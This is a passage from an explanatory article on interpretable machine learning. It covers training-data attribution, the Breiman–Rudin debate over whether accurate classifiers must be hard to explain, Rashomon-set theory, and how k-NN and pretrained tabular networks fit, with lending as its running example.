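Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the two on BERT models that classified film reviews and pairs of sentences. The two rankings of training examples were only modestly correlated. The researchers then removed the top 500 examples for a given case, retrained the model and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell.

| Examples removed | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
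|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 500 most similar (Euclidean distance) | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 500 most influential (influence functions) | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Removing similar examples worked as well as removing influential ones for film reviews, but less well for sentence pairs. When the researchers removed only 50 examples, neither approach was consistently better. Similarity took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per case to compute. Influence functions took about five minutes when they covered five of BERT's layers, but less than a hundredth of a second when limited to the last layer.

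Similarity did worse in a test on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced another way of estimating influence, reports that removing a case's nearest neighbours and retraining had a much smaller effect than removing the examples its method selected. For one image, the nearest neighbour was a polar bear that had a negative influence.

A similar training example can hurt a network's prediction if it belongs to another class. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the most helpful training images for classifying a photo of a samosa were other golden, triangular samosas. The most harmful included similar-looking images of gyoza and apple pie.

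A list can also look sensible without being right. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared methods for finding the training images behind an AI-generated picture of a car. Methods that ranked images by visual similarity alone also returned mostly cars, but removing the images they chose had relatively little effect. The system in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* shows training texts similar to a language model's answer, but its developers describe the result as a substitute for influence, not a causal account.

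In the combined designs, a training example can affect a decision by voting or by changing the learned distance, which changes which examples vote. The list of neighbours shows only the votes. For NN-kNN and ModernNCA, a bank would have to retrain the network to measure the full effect of one borrower's record.

Pretrained networks such as TabICL make this much easier because they use the labelled examples without changing their weights. A bank can see a record's effect by deleting it and running the network again. Doing this for thousands of records is slow, so Benihaddadene and colleagues developed a method that estimates all the effects in under three seconds. On 38 datasets, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with exact deletion for one network and 0.67 for another. However, those scores measure a record's effect on its own prediction. A refused applicant would want to know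 how other people's records affected her case. When the researchers ranked records by their effect on other cases, the correlation for the second network was only 0.33. If the applicant disputes one borrower's record, the bank should delete it and run the network again instead of relying on the estimate.

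## Does a more accurate classifier have to be harder to explain?

KernelICL lost some accuracy when it used few enough neighbours for a loan officer to read. Results like this seem to support the common belief that a classifier can be accurate or easy to explain, but not both. The best-known statement of this belief is in the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics.

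### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman divided his colleagues into data modellers and algorithmic modellers. Data modellers assume that the data came from a process of a certain form, usually a simple one, and estimate its details. They might assume, for example, that every extra thousand euros of debt raises the risk of default by the same amount, and treat their estimate of that amount as a fact about borrowers. Algorithmic modellers look for whatever predicts new cases best, such as a neural network or a random forest, without assuming what form the process takes.

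Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers, partly because many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. So two data modellers can reach opposite conclusions about why people default, even if both their models pass the standard tests.

But Breiman also believed that better predictions usually require more complicated models. He called this the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

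### Rudin's reply

In 2019, Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that Breiman underrated simple models because he considered only weak ones. He mostly had linear models in mind, which are too rigid for many problems. The risk of re-arrest, for instance, falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model can't represent but a generalised additive model can. His decision trees came from CART, a 1984 program that uses rules of thumb to choose its questions and can miss the best tree. Newer programs search directly for the most accurate small tree. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card, as small additive models and small trees do.

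Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had made a similar objection when Breiman's essay appeared. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and nothing he added to the scorecard improved it. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Rudin's best-known example is the secret COMPAS score. On data from one Florida county, three rules predicted re-arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS did. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, this is weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it.

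COMPAS shows how a complicated score can lose accuracy in practice. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

A competition in 2018 provides better evidence. FICO, as Fair Isaac is now called, supplied credit records and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. The organisers hadn't expected a transparent model to do as well, but one of them won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on the same data:

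| Model | Transparent? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 69.7% |
| Single tree with seven end points | Yes | about 72% |
| Neural network with eight layers | No | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% |
| Additive model with 11 features | Yes | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the classifiers' ranking means little. This is only one dataset, but lenders regularly face the same problem.

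These models were about equally accurate but relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled the column showing how much of their available credit people were using, the logistic regression's error measure rose by 23%, while the two-layer additive model's stayed the same. A refused applicant could get a faithful explanation from either model, but the reasons would therefore depend on which one the bank had chosen.

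Rudin also argues that transparency can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting these mistakes improved the predictions by much more.

### From noisy outcomes to simple models

Rudin and her colleagues have a theory of why simple models often do well. It starts with noise, which here means randomness in the outcomes, such as a borrower unexpectedly losing her job.

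Suppose a complex model would be wrong about 2% of borrowers and a simple one about 8% if the features fully determined who repaid. Now suppose that luck reverses 30% of the outcomes at random. If ρ is the share reversed, each model's error rate becomes:

new error = old error × (1 − 2ρ) + ρ

The complex model is now wrong 30.8% of the time and the simple one 33.2%. The gap has shrunk from 6 percentage points to 2.4. With only 200 test loans, random variation could easily obscure a gap that small.

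The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error L is close to the lowest that any model under consideration achieves:

L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

The analyst chooses the tolerance, θ. If θ is 3 percentage points, the simple model is outside the set before the noise and inside it afterwards.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise can lead an analyst to a simple model in four steps:

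1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable.
2. The error on the training examples becomes a less reliable guide to the error on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower tree.
4. A larger share of the simpler models is close to the best of them, so an even simpler one may be good enough.

They tested parts of this argument by adding noise to real data. As they reversed more of the labels, cross-validation selected shallower trees. In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average. Across 19 datasets, they also found that the share of good models fell as the models became more complex. However, they acknowledge that the link between noise and a larger Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments.

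The third step is the easiest to dispute, because analysts can also cope with noise by averaging many models, as a random forest does. The average varies less than a single deep tree, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns, but it is much harder to read. Noise is a reason to make predictions steadier, but doing so doesn't always make the model easier to understand.

### What the theorem requires

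Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) that, under certain conditions, a large Rashomon set (the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one) contains simple models. Every possible model can be pictured as a point on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. The Rashomon set is a region of this map. If every model in the region has a simple one within a distance δ, and the region has room for ten separate circles of radius δ, then each circle contains a simple model, so at least ten simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

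The argument has three conditions:

- **Closeness:** there must be a simple model near every good complex one.
- **Smoothness:** models that make similar predictions must have similar errors.
- **Size:** the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain such circles.

Closeness is the hardest condition to meet if "simple" means readable. A decision tree gives the same answer throughout each region it creates, so it approximates a smooth function in steps. Semenova and colleagues cite a result showing that the error of this approximation can shrink as slowly as N to the power −1/d, where N is the number of steps and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the error could take 1,024 times as many steps, so a tree with seven end points would need about 7,000. Trees do much better when only a few features matter. But the theorem guarantees only a model from the simpler class, which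 may still be too large to read.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues defend the closeness condition by pointing out that a single, deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees exactly. However, that tree may be enormous. Their evidence that about five levels are often enough comes from experiments.

The theorem applies to error measures that change smoothly with the score. This excludes a simple count of mistakes, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can reverse a decision.

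The larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models and 500 of them, chosen at random, are simple. If 1% of all the models are good, the chance that at least one simple model is good is more than 99%. If only one in 10,000 is good, the chance is about 5%. In reality, simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues admit, and most of the theorem's conditions are difficult to check. They suggest comparing several very different methods instead. If the methods are about equally accurate on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

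The theory also helps to explain why a simple model trained to imitate a black box usually loses accuracy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that a black box's predictions contain no noise, since the same input always gets the same prediction, and may follow a very complicated formula. The same kind of simple model may lose no accuracy if it is trained on what borrowers actually did.

### Comparisons on tables

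Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven standard machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They ran 68,500 tests, including an extensive search for good settings, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An earlier comparison by the same group, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, reached the same conclusion with five additive models and six standard methods.

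Even if there is "no strict trade-off", an opaque model could still be more accurate on many datasets. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes a study of nearly 100 datasets in which people could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of them. This implies some loss on the rest. In the TabArena results, the explainable boosting machine also performs moderately worse on average than the best method.

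In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) found a trade-off, but mainly among transparent models. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the introduction of temporary bike lanes. They ranked the models by how hard they are to interpret, first by type and then by number of parameters. Harder models tended to predict better among transparent models, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but not among black boxes, where it was −0.05. Among models with tuned settings, the correlations were 0.38 for transparent models and 0.20 for black boxes.

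This is less of a problem for Rudin than it seems, because she agrees that plain linear models are often too simple and that a little more complexity helps. If accuracy rises from linear models to more flexible transparent ones and then mostly levels off, both findings can be right. But four sets of bicycle counts can't show how common this pattern is.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found that whether a more accurate classifier is harder to explain can depend on how one measures accuracy. They predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could tutor a quarter of the students. They also predicted which houses in a US county would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses.

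| Problem | Model | Overall accuracy | Correct among the quarter ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Boosted trees | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Students | Decision tree | 82% | 58% |
| Houses | Boosted trees | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |

The best transparent model was within about one percentage point of the best black box in overall accuracy on both problems. But overall accuracy doesn't show the seven-point lead that boosted trees had in the last column, which is what matters to assessors who can visit only a quarter of the houses.

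### Do people understand the transparent models better?

Both sides of the debate usually assume they know which models are easy to understand. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one transparent model (a linear model or a small tree) and one random forest, with or without SHAP scores. They had to predict the model's output for a given student or house, then name the feature that most influenced its outputs overall.

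On average, people did about equally well with both kinds of model, and they found the transparent ones more confusing. They were worst at naming the most important feature when shown a decision tree, because many chose the question at the top. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed people.

The study has clear weaknesses. Each person did each task only once per model, and some misunderstood the question about the most important feature. Everyone also saw a list of the features that mattered most overall, which made the random forest less of a black box. The tasks didn't test whether people knew why the model had made a particular decision. Someone may correctly guess that a random forest will flag a student with many absences but have no way to check whether the absences were the reason, which they could do with a small tree by following its questions.

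The results therefore don't refute Rudin's argument about faithfulness, but they show that a bank can't assume its staff will understand a model just because it fits on a page.

### Noisy and noise-free problems

Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones is about noisy problems, such as lending or re-arrest. She distinguishes these from problems with almost no noise, such as recognising objects in photos. The photo is enough to determine whether it contains a chair, so a classifier that finds the right pattern can be right nearly every time. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. In her view, Breiman was wrong because his own examples, such as predicting ozone levels, were noisy.

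This explains much of the disagreement, but noise alone doesn't determine whether a simple model will be good enough. Handwritten digits have almost no noise, yet nearly any method classifies them well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the large differences between the digits, which allow many different models to be accurate. The Rashomon set is likely to be small only when there is little noise and the correct rule is complicated.

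The amount of noise also depends on the features. A bank that knows only applicants' incomes can't tell which of them will lose their jobs. If it also sees every payment into and out of their accounts, it may notice that someone's salary has stopped. Some of what looked random then becomes predictable, and a complex model might find patterns that a scorecard misses. So evidence from 23 columns of credit history may not apply to a lender with thousands of transactions per customer.

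Some problems combine noisy outcomes with raw inputs, such as predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient will be alive in five years. Chance plays a large part in the outcome, so the theory seems to favour a simple model. But no short list of rules about single pixels is likely to be nearly as accurate as a good network, so the closeness condition probably fails. Rudin's claim about simple models is strongest for data whose features already mean something, and someone would first have to turn the X-ray into such features.

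Noise narrows the accuracy gap between models but doesn't close it. In the loan example, the complex model still makes 2.4 fewer mistakes per 100 applications. Anyone who calls the two models "about equally good" is choosing to accept those extra mistakes in return for a readable model.

### Do pretrained networks weaken Rudin's case?

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks hadn't "made a dent" in many noisy problems. Since then, pretrained networks have overtaken boosted trees on public benchmarks such as TabArena. The commercial analyst AIMultiple reports that these networks lead on small, medium and large tables, judged by how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

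| Tables | Best pretrained network | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numbers only | 93.7% | 91.2% (logistic regression) |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, numbers and categories | 85.5% | 83.4% (CatBoost) |
| More than 10,000 rows, numbers only | 99.6% | 97.0% (XGBoost) |

The result for the largest tables fits Rudin's theory. A score of 99.6% is possible only if the features almost determine the outcome, so these problems contain very little noise. The medium-sized tables are a better test, because even the best model is far from perfect. The network beats CatBoost there by only 2.1 points, but CatBoost was the best of the older methods, so a transparent method would presumably have been further behind. Rudin's statement that networks can't help with noisy problems therefore looks too strong.

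The Rashomon argument still holds, because it concerns whether a good simple model exists, and a better network doesn't remove any simple models. But the better network raises the accuracy that a simple model needs to count as good. A scorecard within one percentage point of boosted trees may be three points behind a pretrained network, which would exclude it from the Rashomon set if the tolerance is one point.

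Developers may also be able to make the new networks more transparent. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2026) adapts a network for tabular data so that users can see the separate effect of each feature, and reports that the adapted network can match the accuracy of black boxes. KernelICL's network also lost almost no accuracy with its tuned vote. But separate effects leave out interactions between features, and the vote involved too many training examples for a person to read, so neither model is simple in Rudin's sense.

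Rudin's policy proposals don't depend on whether more accurate classifiers are always harder to explain. She suggested in 2019 that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same problem. A bank would then have to measure the difference in accuracy on its own loans before citing it to justify secrecy or complexity.

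### Where k-NN fits

k-NN seems to support Breiman, since it is easy to explain and often inaccurate. But the explainable boosting machine's better results on tables have already shown that transparency isn't what holds k-NN back.

k-NN isn't simple in Breiman's or Rudin's sense either. Its procedure takes one sentence to describe, but the classifier includes every stored case, and the boundary between its classes can be extremely irregular. It wouldn't fit on an index card. Only its individual decisions are short.

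The Rashomon argument also doesn't imply that k-NN will be accurate. There are millions of small decision trees, so some may well lie close to a good complex model. Plain k-NN with a fixed distance formula gives only one model for each value of k. Even if thousands of models are nearly optimal, there is no particular reason for any of them to be a k-NN model. Learning the distance formula from the data allows many more k-NN models, which is probably why it improves accuracy so much.

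Noise leads an analyst to use shallower decision trees, which are easier to read, but a larger k in k-NN, so that the explanation of a decision includes 25 or 100 borrowers' records instead of one.

If the data has no noise and the distance measure is good, k-NN can classify accurately with a single neighbour. It can therefore give its shortest explanations without losing accuracy on problems such as recognising objects in photos, but there a good distance measure has to come from an opaque neural network. In lending, k-NN usually needs a long list of neighbours to reach its best accuracy, whereas a scorecard can be both short and accurate.
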